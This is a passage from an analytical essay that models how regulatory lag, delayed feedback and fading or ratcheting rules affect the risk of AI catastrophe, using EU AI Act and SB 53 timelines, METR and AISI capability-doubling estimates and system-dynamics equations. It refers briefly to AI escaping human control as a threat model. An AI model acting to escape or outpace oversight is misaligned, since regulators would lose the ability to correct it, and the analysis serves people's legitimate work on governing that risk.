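| Stage | EU rules for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | EU rules for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Nov 2022 to Jun 2023 (6 months) | Nov 2022 to Feb 2024 (14) | Feb 2020 to Apr 2021 (14) |
| Decision | Jun 2023 to Jun 2024 (12) | Feb 2024 to Sep 2025 (20) | Apr 2021 to Jun 2024 (38) |
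| Implementation | Jun 2024 to Aug 2025 (14) | Sep 2025 to Jan 2026 (3) | Jun 2024 to Dec 2027 (42) |
| Enforcement | Aug 2025 to Aug 2026 (12) | None | None |

Recognition is the hardest stage to assign a date. The first two columns start with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which is a judgment call but gives both laws the same starting point. The European Commission's original AI Act proposal of April 2021 had no duties specifically for general-purpose models, and the European Parliament voted to add some in June 2023. California lawmakers introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The governor vetoed it that September, and SB 53 became law a year later. No single event prompted the high-risk rules, so the third column starts with a Commission white paper.

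California had enforceable duties 37 months after the release of ChatGPT, and the EU had them after 44 months. The EU's high-risk rules will have taken nearly eight years.

That last figure includes a postponement. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the amending law to July 27, 2026. The law moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. AI built into products such as medical devices has until August 2028. According to the law's recitals, as reported in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU postponed the duties because technical standards arrived late and national authorities were not set up on time. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, writes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*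 that the EU only gave itself more time.

The lag is even longer for systems already on the market. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system sold before the new date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

Rules can also apply before authorities can enforce them. The Act's bans on practices such as manipulative AI have applied since February 2025, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that national authorities received enforcement powers only on August 2, 2026. The gap was 18 months, and in practice longer in countries that had not yet set up an authority.

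The postponement probably matters little for estimates of catastrophe, because the postponed high-risk rules mostly concern decisions about individuals and the safety of ordinary products. The Omnibus did not change the dates of the rules on systemic risk from the largest general-purpose models. A modeller who used the postponement to estimate regulatory lag would therefore be relying on rules that probably have little to do with catastrophe.

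Regulators may also learn late that AI progress has sped up. METR's staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that a public document on one of Anthropic's models had put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and that METR's figure was higher because it included models the company had not yet released. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence and that companies currently decide whether groups like METR get access. Someone who relied on public information would therefore have measured regulatory lag from a later date than METR.

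### Converting months into doublings

The effect of a regulatory lag on risk depends on how much the hazard grows during the lag. The closest published measure of that growth is the time horizon, which METR uses to track AI progress. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model would have a 50 percent chance of completing.

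METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. More recently it has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same method to hacking tasks, at 80 percent reliability. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, down from an estimate of 8 months made three months earlier. Two newer models have since exceeded both trends. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking tasks at 50 percent reliability, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers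 find*.

| Interval | Months | Doublings at 4 months (METR) | Doublings at 4.7 months (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, from signature to effect | 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| The EU's postponement for stand-alone high-risk systems | 16 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| SB 53, all stages | 37 | 9.3 | 7.9 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, all stages | 44 | 11.0 | 9.4 |

The last two rows show how many doublings would occur during lags of that length at the current pace. Progress was slower for part of the time lawmakers were writing these rules, so fewer doublings actually occurred. Progress could also be faster from now on. If METR's estimate for Anthropic applied to task length across the industry, a four-month doubling time would shrink to about two months (1.3 to 3.1 months over METR's range of uncertainty).

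The doubling time is fairly solid for an estimate of this kind. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This doesn't affect the conversion of a regulatory lag into doublings, which depends only on the doubling time, but it would affect a law triggered at a particular task length. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months at the current pace.

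### Doublings of task length are not doublings of danger

Nobody has measured how fast the hazard of an AI catastrophe doubles. A simple way to express the gap is to suppose that the hazard rises as some power, a, of the time horizon. A lag of L months then costs

k = a × L/T

hazard doublings, where T is the doubling time of task length. If a = 1, danger doubles whenever task length does. If a = 0.5, it takes two doublings of task length to double the danger once.

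The unknown exponent a can matter as much as the lag itself. SB 53 took effect three months after it was signed. With that lag, a doubling time of four months and a step response, the risk in the worked example is 23.8 percent if a = 0.5, 28.2 percent if a = 1 and 40.0 percent if a = 2. With no lag it would be 20.2 percent.

The value of a could be well below 1. METR's tasks have clear success criteria that a computer can check, and most real work does not. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data on the work that AI does inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the systems could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after his adjustments) and nine minutes at Google, while extrapolations from benchmarks gave figures 33 and 41 times longer. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.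 METR's November 2026 update suggests that AI is also weaker at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. If taking control from humans requires that kind of judgment, task length exaggerates how fast the danger is growing.

But an AI might cause a catastrophe mainly through abilities that a computer can check, such as breaking into systems, and AISI's figures suggest that these are growing fast. The abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to the title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

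More data might not be enough to estimate a. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale on which one extra unit always means the same improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. On this view a isn't a fixed number. It could be close to zero for several doublings and then jump when models acquire some critical ability. Converting months to hazard doublings therefore requires an assumption about a, and anyone who does so should state the value they use and try others.

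### Lag in the worked example

When the hazard doubles steadily, a lag has the same effect as a later trigger. If the signal reaches the trigger when the hazard is c, and the response takes effect k doublings later, the hazard will have grown to c × 2^k by then. A lag of one doubling moves the baseline trigger from 1/4 to 1/2, which uses up one of the two doublings of margin.

The same reasoning applies to gradual responses. At hazard x, the government is acting on the signal from k doublings ago, so the strength of the response is R(x/2^k). With a lag of one doubling, the capped linear response reaches its cap at x = 1 instead of x = 1/2, and the saturating response reaches half strength at x = 1/2 instead of x = 1/4.

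The table gives the risk for the four forms. Each reaches half strength at x = 1/4 when there is no lag, and the starting risk is 50 percent with E = 0.9. (A lag can also make policy overshoot and swing back, which the next section takes up.)

| Response | No lag | Lag of 1 doubling | Lag of 2 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 20.2% | 31.7% | 50.0% |
| Linear, capped at x = 1/2 | 20.2% | 31.7% | 41.6% |
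| Saturating, n = 1 | 27.4% | 33.8% | 39.5% |
| Saturating, n = 2 | 24.1% | 33.9% | 42.8% |

With no lag, the step response ties with the linear response for the lowest risk, because it is at full strength while most of the cumulative hazard builds up. With a lag of two doublings, the step response is the worst of the four, because the risky period ends before it starts. By then the gradual responses have reached half strength and have already removed some of the hazard. The saturating response with n = 1 does best in the last column because it rises most at low levels of hazard.

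The step response becomes the worst of the four once the lag exceeds about 1.4 doublings, when the margin is about 0.6 of a doubling. It is also the most sensitive to lag, with risk rising by 30 percentage points between the first column and the last, compared with 12 for the saturating response with n = 1. If a modeller gives even odds to no lag and a lag of two doublings, the average risk is 30.9 percent for the linear response, about 33.4 percent for both saturating responses, and 35.1 percent for the step response.

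A lag of a fixed number of months also adds more risk when AI progress speeds up. If the hazard doubles whenever the length of hacking tasks AI can complete does, an eight-month lag spans one doubling at AISI's earlier estimate of an eight-month doubling time and 1.7 doublings at its later estimate of 4.7 months. For the step, the shorter doubling time raises the risk from 31.7 to 43.8 percent.

A lag is no longer equivalent to a later trigger if the hazard grows faster as it gets larger. In Gan's full-speed scenario, a five-month lag spans about 1.3 doublings on average during the first 13 months and 4.6 at the end. A forecaster who expects AI to accelerate its own development should therefore give more weight to when the lag occurs than to its average length.

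### Is the lag overstated?

One objection to the four stages is that they start with no law in place, when existing law applies to an AI product on the day it appears. Governments may therefore be faster than the stages make them look. Liu considers governance lag the main risk of AI-driven robots, but writes that the lag does not imply a regulatory vacuum, since binding rules already cover much of the robots' physical safety. Similarly, the EU recently banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, but National Law Review points out that other laws already address such conduct.

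Regulators can act quickly under existing law. On March 30, 2023, ten days after a data leak at ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked the service there and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. At a four-month doubling time, ten days is less than a tenth of a doubling. But the authority was enforcing privacy law, which barely covers an AI system escaping human control. As Liu complained about robots, many rules exist, but there are gaps between them.

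Executives can also act faster than legislatures. President Biden's order on AI safety came 11 months after the release of ChatGPT, while the EU was still negotiating its AI law. President Trump later revoked the order, so a modeller who assumes a short lag for executive action should also assume a higher chance that the action will be reversed.

Legislatures can sometimes act quickly. The Digital Omnibus became law eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025, while the original AI Act took 38 months. Parliament added the ban on intimate imagery during the negotiations, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), and the ban applies from December 2, 2026, about a year after the proposal. Even so, at the current pace, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles twice in eight months. The law also mainly postponed duties, which may be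 easier to agree on than imposing them.

These few cases were chosen because they were quick, so they show how short a lag can be but are weak evidence of how long it usually is.

The best argument that lag is overstated is that people can agree on triggers in advance. Liu proposes rules that automatically start help for workers when deployment passes a set level. Such a rule moves the decision ahead of the signal, so only detection and execution add to the lag. OpenAI's response to Astra, which took 25 days from the first warning to the Critical designation, worked roughly like this. At a four-month doubling time, a 25-day lag is about a fifth of a doubling. In the worked example (with a = 1), it would raise the risk only from 20.2 to about 22 percent.

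The 37 months that California spent on SB 53 and the 44 that the EU spent on its rules for general-purpose models won't delay the use of those laws against a new danger, because they are already in force. They would help only if their existing duties were strong enough. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. If lawmakers wanted to order a developer to stop training a model, they would probably need a new law, and the decision stage would start again.

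A modeller can represent this as a weak response already in force and a strong one that arrives after a lag. Suppose existing law removes a fifth of the hazard until the strong response replaces it. With a lag of one doubling, the risk is 26.8 percent, compared with 31.7 percent without the existing law. With a lag of two doublings, it is 42.6 percent instead of 50.

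## Overshoot and oscillation from delayed feedback

In the worked example, a lag only delays the response, because the hazard keeps rising whatever the government does. But governments may also respond to signals that their own policies affect, such as the number of AI incidents. If new rules reduce incidents, the pressure for rules falls too. When officials see the effects of their policies late, they keep tightening the rules after they have solved the problem, then keep loosening them after it has come back.

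*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) criticises AI regulation for neglecting this kind of feedback. Companies respond to risk categories by redesigning or relabelling their products, and the effects may appear long after a rule comes into force. The paper contains no model or data, so it doesn't show how much the feedback matters. System dynamics, which the MIT engineer Jay Forrester founded in the 1950s, has standard models of such feedback. Forrester wanted to know why factory production fluctuates more than consumers' purchases.

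### Stocks, flows and balancing loops

A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as the goods in a warehouse. Flows add to it or take from it. A balancing loop compares the stock with a target and adjusts a flow to close the gap. A thermostat, for instance, turns the heating on when heat escaping through the walls leaves a room too cold. In AI policy, the stock might be the number of models in use without adequate safeguards. Developers add to it by releasing such models and reduce it by adding safeguards or withdrawing models.

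A feedback loop with one stock and no delay does not oscillate, according to a teaching paper from MIT OpenCourseWare, but adding a delay can make it oscillate. John Sterman's *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (2015) gives the example of a shower and lists its typical behaviour as "freeze-then-burn". The bather turns up the heat, feels no change because the hot water is still in the pipe, and turns it up again.

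Sterman calls goods that have been ordered but have not yet arrived the supply line. A manager who ignores the supply line keeps ordering until the goods arrive, and ends up with too many. In regulation, the supply line is the rules that lawmakers have passed but that do not yet apply. A regulator who looks only at current incidents could add new rules when those already passed would have been enough.

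Some overshoot is unavoidable. In one of Sterman's exercises, a factory makes and sells 10,000 units a week. Orders suddenly rise to 11,000, and the factory needs four weeks to change its output. By then it has sold 4,000 units from its inventory. Raising output to 11,000 would only stop the inventory from shrinking. To rebuild it, the factory has to produce more than it sells for a while, for example 12,000 units a week for four weeks. Similarly, a regulator whose testers fall behind after a burst of new models has to test faster than the long-run rate until the backlog is gone. A temporary surge in regulation is therefore weak evidence that a government has overreacted.

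Sterman distinguishes this overshoot from repeated swings, which depend on how people make decisions. In another simulation, orders rise 20 percent at a firm that takes its supply line into account. The rate at which the firm starts production peaks 42 percent above its original level, then settles smoothly at the new one.

### The simplest equation with a delay

Let u be the gap between the policy a government wants and the policy it has. Suppose the government closes the gap at a rate b, but acts on information that is Δ months old:

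u′(t) = −b·u(t − Δ).

This is the thermostatic model's second equation with a lag, a fixed preferred level, and b in place of m. Without the delay, the government would close about 63 percent of the gap in one time constant, 1/b. *The shower equation* (Budd, 2021) uses the same equation for water temperature.

To solve it, try u = e^(at). This works if a = −b·e^(−aΔ). Writing y = −aΔ turns the condition into

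y = bΔ·e^y.

The line y meets the curve bΔ·e^y only if bΔ is at most 1/e, about 0.37. In that case a is negative, and the gap closes smoothly. If bΔ is larger, the solutions are all complex, so the gap swings back and forth across zero.

The swings stay the same size when a = iω, which marks the boundary between shrinking and growing. Substituting this into the condition gives cos(ωΔ) = 0 and ω = b·sin(ωΔ). The first solution is ωΔ = π/2 with ω = b, so the boundary is bΔ = π/2, about 1.57. The swings die out below this value and grow above it. At the boundary, a full cycle takes 2π/ω, or four times the delay.

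If the time constant is six months, the gap closes smoothly for delays up to about 2.2 months, and the swings die out for delays up to about 9.4 months. The table shows what happens when a gap suddenly opens. (The figures here, and those computed from the worked example below, are illustrative.)

| Delay | bΔ | First overshoot, as a share of the original gap | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.33 | None | Smooth return |
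| 3 months | 0.50 | 4% | Swings die out |
| 6 months | 1.00 | 50% | Swings die out |
| 9 months | 1.50 | 100% | Swings die out slowly |
| 12 months | 2.00 | 150% | Swings grow |

With a six-month delay, the government starts to act in month 6 and closes the gap by month 12. But it is still responding to the gap it saw in month 6, so it keeps tightening. By month 18 policy is too strict by half of the original gap. The government then loosens, again for too long, and by month 32 policy is too lax by about a quarter of the original gap.

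Whether the swings grow depends on the product of b and Δ, so a slow government can prevent growing swings by correcting weakly. If the lag were 37 months, as it was in California between ChatGPT's release and enforceable duties, the time constant of the correction (1/b) would have to be at least two years. Such a weak correction would do little against a danger that doubles every few months.

### An S-shaped response

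The linear equation unrealistically allows swings to grow forever and assumes that the people under regulation make no choices. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) changes both features. It is a preprint by a single independent researcher about institutions in general, such as financial supervisors and content moderators, and its parameters do not come from data on AI.

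Let x be the share of people or firms that behave "radically", meaning that they push against the institution's rules. Radical behaviour brings a net benefit a but risks a punishment that costs C. The institution punishes with probability p, which depends on the value of x a time Δ earlier:

x′(t) = x(1 − x)·[a − C·p(x(t − Δ))].

The factor x(1 − x) slows the change when nearly everyone behaves the same way. The function p is an S-shaped curve, similar to the saturating response with a high n, and the parameter k sets how sharply it rises around its midpoint. With no delay, x settles at x*, where p = a/C, because the expected punishment there cancels the benefit.

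Close to x*, Itkin's equation reduces to the linear one, with b = C·x*(1 − x*)·p′(x*). Setting bΔ = π/2 gives the critical delay:

Δc = π / [2·k·a·x*(1 − x*)·(1 − a/C)].

A sharper response (a larger k) shortens the critical delay Δc. In Itkin's example (a = 2, C = 7, k = 10 and a midpoint of 0.72), the critical delay is 0.47 time units, and it falls to 0.25 if k is 20. A step response is the limiting case of an infinitely sharp curve, so its critical delay would be zero, although a short delay would cause only small swings. In the worked example, the step response did as well as the linear one when there was no lag, but the response in that example could not push the hazard back below the trigger.

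Itkin also proves that when the delay exceeds the critical value, the swings settle into a cycle of fixed size. That size increases gradually from zero as the delay gets longer.

### The simulation with 240 agents

Itkin then tested the idea in a simulated network of 240 agents over 500 time steps. At each step, an agent chooses loyal, moderate or radical behaviour. More radical behaviour brings a larger reward and a larger punishment. The institution averages the agents' activity, giving more weight to more visible agents, and bases its punishment on the average from Δ steps earlier.

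Itkin compared three types of agent. Fixed agents choose at random with constant probabilities and ignore the institution. Reactive agents apply a threshold rule to current signals and have no memory. Learning agents keep running estimates of the reward from each choice. Itkin ran each combination of agent type and delay 50 times and called a run "runaway" if the radical share exceeded 40 percent at any point in its second half. The table shows the number of runaway runs.

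| Delay in steps | Fixed agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

Reactive agents turn radical as soon as the alarm drops. The punishment comes late, they retreat, the alarm drops again, and the cycle repeats. Runs with reactive agents change abruptly as the delay grows, from 90 percent stable at two steps to 62 percent runaway at three. Learning agents remember past punishments, so they take less advantage of each quiet period. Fixed agents do not respond to the institution, so there is no feedback.

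A sharper response also made the learning agents less stable. With the delay fixed at 15 steps, the share of runaway runs rose from 16 percent at k = 3 to 64 percent at k = 40, with most of the increase between k = 7 and k = 15. When Itkin also let the institution learn how hard to punish, runaway runs fell from 32 to 20 percent, but oscillating runs rose from 32 to 40 percent. With only 50 runs of each kind, the fall in runaway runs could be chance.

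The ranking of the three types is more reliable than the percentages. With a cutoff of 50 percent instead of 40, only 64 percent of reactive runs with a 20-step delay count as runaway. The time steps don't correspond to months, so the critical delay of two to three steps doesn't show how quickly an AI regulator must act. Itkin notes that delay does not always destabilise a system, and cites a 2012 study by Iijima of a class of models in which delay makes no difference.

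Applying the result to AI requires knowing whether developers behave more like the reactive agents or the learning ones, which nobody appears to have measured. A developer that cuts safety work whenever regulators look away would be reactive, while one that expects regulators to return, or fears for its reputation, would be closer to the learning type.

### A model of trust in AI

*Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) models AI directly but leaves out the regulator. It describes how public trust in government uses of AI and controversies about those uses affect each other. Each person's trust depends on their initial view, the trust of people around them and the current level of controversy. Controversy depends on past trust and past controversies, with older controversies counting for less.

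The model has memory but no explicit lag. The parameter γ is the share of accumulated past influence that carries over to the next step, and β is the extent to which one controversy contributes to the next. A disturbance dies out if the spectral radius, the factor by which disturbances eventually shrink or grow at each step, is below 1. In the simulations, this boundary was close to γ + β = 1. With γ = 0.5, for instance, trust recovered as long as β was below about 0.5.

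Beyond the boundary, trust and controversy in the simulations moved steadily away from their starting balance. The equations also allow oscillation, but only when trust and controversy strongly affect each other, which the simulations did not cover. A single scandal, however large, cannot make a stable system unstable. When Lai and colleagues added a sudden burst of controversy halfway through a simulation, its effects faded in all three social networks they tested.

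The trust model becomes less stable when controversies linger in public memory, whereas Itkin's agents become more stable when they remember punishments. Neither model has been checked against data, and Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their linear equations leave out saturation and tipping points. Their model still shows a problem with using public controversy as the signal in a risk estimate, because controversy can grow by feeding on itself, or fade, while the danger stays the same.

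### Evidence from epidemics

Epidemics provide a case where researchers can measure both the danger and people's response to it. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, modified a standard epidemic model so that people reduce contact when daily deaths rise. If δ is the daily death rate, transmission is divided by

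1 + (δ/δc)^k,

so it falls by half when deaths reach δc. This is a saturating response.

In a standard model, infections peak once enough people are immune, then fall quickly. With the feedback, deaths level off long before that. When deaths fall, people relax and infections recover, and when deaths rise, people become more careful. The plateau is at

δ = δc·(R0 − 1)^(1/k),

where R0 is the number of people one patient would infect in a population with no immunity and no change in behaviour. With R0 = 3, k = 2 and δc = 50 deaths a day in a population of ten million, the plateau is about 71 deaths a day. People's tolerance for deaths, δc, therefore largely determines how many die each day.

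Deaths also come later than infections, so people react to old information. When the simulated time from hospital admission to death increased from 7 to 28 days, the swings around the plateau became larger.

Weitz and colleagues compared the model with deaths and Google mobility data from 17 American states in the spring of 2020. Deaths generally fell much more slowly than they had risen, as the model predicts. But in most states people began to move around more before deaths had peaked, which contradicts the simple model. The model reproduced this pattern when it included fatigue, with people gradually giving up on distancing. Fatigue could therefore explain the data, but other explanations remain possible, and the data covered only the first wave. The finding that longer delays produce larger swings comes only from simulations.

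Weitz and colleagues also warn that modellers who leave out behavioural responses attribute every fall in cases to outside causes such as lockdowns. Similarly, an analyst who sees AI incidents decline after a new law could overestimate the law's effect if developers had already become more careful on their own.

### When the bad outcome is permanent

Epidemics can have several waves because each one ends. But if a peak in the danger from AI led to human extinction or permanent loss of control, no later correction could make up for it.

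The probability of catastrophe over a given period depends on the cumulative hazard, so swings in danger raise it only if they raise the average hazard. They do if each unit of danger doubles the hazard, because one unit more adds more hazard than one unit less removes. Suppose a steady level of danger would give a 10 percent risk over some period, and the danger instead follows a sine wave around that level. If it rises and falls by one unit, the risk is 11.2 percent. With two units it is 15.0 percent, and with three it is 22.4 percent.

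Peaks matter most if catastrophe follows as soon as the danger passes some level, and an average can hide them. In all of Itkin's runaway runs, the radical share exceeded 40 percent at some point but averaged no more than 30 percent over the second half of the run. If 40 percent had been the fatal level, the average would have looked safe.

When the hazard is rising, the timing of swings in policy also matters. Suppose that, in the worked example, policy is at full strength for one of the last two doublings and absent for the other. The risk is 31.7 percent if the strict phase falls in the last doubling and 41.6 percent if it falls in the one before. Constant half strength in both gives 36.8 percent. The average strength of policy is the same in all three cases, so a modeller who knew only the average could not distinguish them.

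### Where the equation does not apply

A response that starts once and stays on, like the step in the baseline case, can come too late or be too strict, but it cannot oscillate.

The danger also cannot fall again if nobody can reverse what caused it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. In system dynamics terms, the stock of dangerous capability has an inflow but no outflow, so any overshoot is permanent. Suppose the hazard doubles every six months, and a policy meant to stop its growth at 0.001 a month takes effect a year late. The hazard then stops growing at 0.004 a month. The risk of catastrophe over the next five years is about 21 percent, compared with 6 percent if the policy had taken effect on time. This argument applies less to safeguards, monitoring and access to models that a company runs on its own computers, since developers can tighten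 or loosen these.

The swings also don't show up when the danger rises steadily. In the earlier thermostatic example with a six-month doubling time, policy stayed at a third of the preferred level. With a six-month lag, the government responds to a gap half as large as the current one, so policy stays at a fifth of the preferred level and never overshoots.

The risky period may also be too short for a full cycle. Near the stability boundary, a cycle takes about four times the delay, so a one-year lag gives a four-year cycle. If the hazard doubles every six months, the last two doublings take only one year. For legislation, the main concern is therefore the first overshoot and the loosening that might follow it. Repeated swings are more plausible inside companies, where lags are shorter. A 25-day lag like that in OpenAI's response to Astra would give a cycle of about 100 days.

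OpenAI paused training in August 2026, restarted, and paused again in September. Two pauses are too few to tell whether this is the start of a cycle, and separate events could explain each of them. The reversal of US federal policy in January 2025 is also poor evidence of delayed feedback, because it followed a change of president. To identify this kind of oscillation, researchers would need to show that policy loosened because the danger signal had fallen, and that the signal then rose again because policy had loosened.

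## Responses that fade, ratchet or stay on

The step response in the worked example stays at full strength until the risky period ends. A real response may weaken or end sooner if officials stop enforcing a rule or a new government repeals it. Some rules outlast the crisis that produced them. The usual ways to model these patterns are decay, a ratchet and hysteresis.

### Three formulas for persistence

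Under decay, a response loses strength at a steady rate. If it takes effect at time t₀ and has a half-life of h months, then

R(t) = 2^(−(t − t₀)/h).

For a ratchet, let r(s) be the strength that an ordinary response function gives for a signal s. The ratchet keeps the highest value reached so far:

R(t) = the maximum of r(s(u)) over all times u up to t.

Hysteresis needs two signal levels, c_on for switching on and a lower one, c_off, for switching off:

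R(t) = 1 if s(t) ≥ c_on,

R(t) = 0 if s(t) ≤ c_off, and

R(t) keeps its previous value if s(t) lies between them.

On a graph with the signal on the horizontal axis and the strength of the response on the vertical axis, a rule that switches on at c_on and off at a lower level, c_off, traces a rectangle. As the signal rises from zero, the response stays at the bottom until c_on, where it jumps to the top. If the signal then falls, the response stays at the top until c_off, where it drops back. Between the two levels, the response depends on whether the rule was already in force. If c_off equals c_on, the rectangle becomes an ordinary step. If the signal never falls to c_off, the response behaves like a ratchet.

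The hazard in the worked example only rises, so if regulators respond to the hazard itself, a ratchet and a response with hysteresis both give the baseline risk of 20.2 percent. They give different results when the signal regulators respond to can fall.

### Why attention fades

The classic account of decay is the issue-attention cycle, which Downs (1972) drew from the American environmental movement in *Up and Down with Ecology*. He argued that public alarm about a problem follows this cycle more than real conditions. Experts worry about a problem before the public notices it. A dramatic event then causes alarm and confidence in a quick solution. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, lose interest and turn to another issue.

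In a passage reprinted in Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), Downs writes that the agencies and programmes created during the alarm almost always persist after public attention declines. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was still running after poverty had faded as a public issue, though with far less money than it would have needed to reduce poverty decisively.

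Downs relied on his own impressions, but Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested his idea in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In defence, 3 percent of the changes came in the 1930s, 61 percent in the 1940s and 20 percent in the 1950s. Where activity peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, it was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. Because the count includes abolitions, it is a better measure of government attention to an area than of how strict policy was.

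Downs expected the issue-attention cycle mostly for problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit many other people, and are not exciting in themselves. AI catastrophe risk fits the first two conditions, since almost nobody suffers from a catastrophe beforehand and many people benefit from AI. It fits the third less well, because each new model puts AI back in the news.

### A fading response in the worked example

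Suppose the response begins at full strength at the trigger c and then decays. When the hazard has reached x, log₂(x/c) doublings have passed since the trigger. Putting this into the decay formula gives

R(x) = (x/c)^(−q),

where q is the hazard doubling time divided by the half-life. Adding up over x from c to 1 gives

H = ln 2 × [1 − 0.9 × (c^q − c)/(1 − q)].

If q = 1, the fraction becomes c × ln(1/c). With c = 1/4 and a half-life of two doublings, q is 1/2, the bracket is 0.55 and the risk is 31.7 percent. A permanent response that started one doubling late would give the same result. (These figures, and the others computed from the worked example below, are illustrative.)

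| Trigger | Permanent response | Half-life of 4 doublings | Half-life of 2 doublings | Half-life of 1 doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1/2 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 35.3% | 37.9% |
| x = 1/4 (baseline) | 20.2% | 26.9% | 31.7% | 37.9% |
| x = 1/8 | 13.7% | 26.1% | 33.5% | 41.2% |
| x = 1/16 | 10.3% | 28.1% | 36.8% | 44.3% |

An earlier trigger always helps if the response is permanent, but it can hurt if the response fades. With a half-life of two doublings, the best trigger is x = 1/4, because an earlier response would lose too much of its strength by the last doubling, when half of the cumulative hazard accrues. This assumes that the government gets only one chance to respond. If a new incident or a scheduled review restores the response to full strength, acting early regains most of its value.

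Faster AI progress, which makes the hazard double sooner, makes a lag of a fixed number of months more harmful but decay with a fixed half-life less harmful, because the response has less time to fade. With a half-life of one year, the risk is 37.9 percent if the hazard doubles every twelve months, 31.7 percent if it doubles every six, and 28.7 percent if it doubles every four.

If Downs is right that institutions survive, the response should fade to a floor instead of to zero. If half of the response is permanent and the other half fades with a half-life of one doubling, the risk is 29.6 percent instead of 37.9 percent.

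### Why rules outlast a crisis

The economic historian Robert Higgs proposed the ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). According to the Independent Institute's summary of the book, a series of national crises wore down the traditional barriers to the growth of the US government and had effects that long outlasted them. In *Government Growth*, Higgs describes a partial ratchet, in which governments reversed much, but not all, of their wartime expansion. New York City's rent controls, for instance, date from the Second World War.

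The spending data support this only in part. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined US federal spending since 1800 and found apparent ratchets at the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. After he allowed for war-related spending and for the tendency of one year's spending to resemble the last, only those at the First World War and the Depression remained. Both coincided with a general rise in the growth rate of spending, which casts doubt on the theory. But Hercowitz and Strawczynski (2004), in *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending*, found a partial ratchet in rich countries between 1975 and 1998: government spending rose as a share of the economy in recessions and fell only partly back in expansions. Higgs replies to economists, in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*,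 that spending figures don't measure the scope and power of government. This objection matters for AI because most of the response would be rules rather than spending.

Evidence on laws themselves is more direct. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?*, by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff (posting as zdgroff, 2023), compares more than 800 policies that narrowly passed or narrowly failed in US state referendums since 1900. Because the votes were close, the two groups should have been similar in other ways. A hundred years later, just under 80 percent of the policies that had passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had failed. Freitas-Groff estimates that the half-life of this difference is about 50 years. If the hazard doubles every six months, that half-life spans 100 doublings, and the risk in the worked example would be 20.5 percent, almost the same as with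 a permanent response.

He attributes this to people no longer thinking about a policy after the vote. Low attention would then keep a law on the books, whereas in Downs's account it weakens the effort behind the law. Both can happen at once, since the text of an AI law might last for decades while its regulator loses staff and funding. A modeller should therefore treat the decay of enforcement separately from repeal.

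Other policies are less durable. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* describes a study of all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003, which found that they were often cut, changed or eliminated, especially when control of Congress switched parties. Programmes usually need new money, so opponents can end one by blocking its funding, without repealing a law. *The roots of legislative durability*, which traced 268,935 provisions of US federal law, found that the most durable ones had followed lengthy deliberation. This suggests that an AI law rushed through Congress to shorten the lag might also be easier to undo.

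Ragusa reports in *Undoing Past Policies* that Congress is most likely to repeal a law within ten years of passing it, and that the chance then drops sharply. If the dangerous period of AI development is short, all of it could fall within the years when repeal is most likely.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

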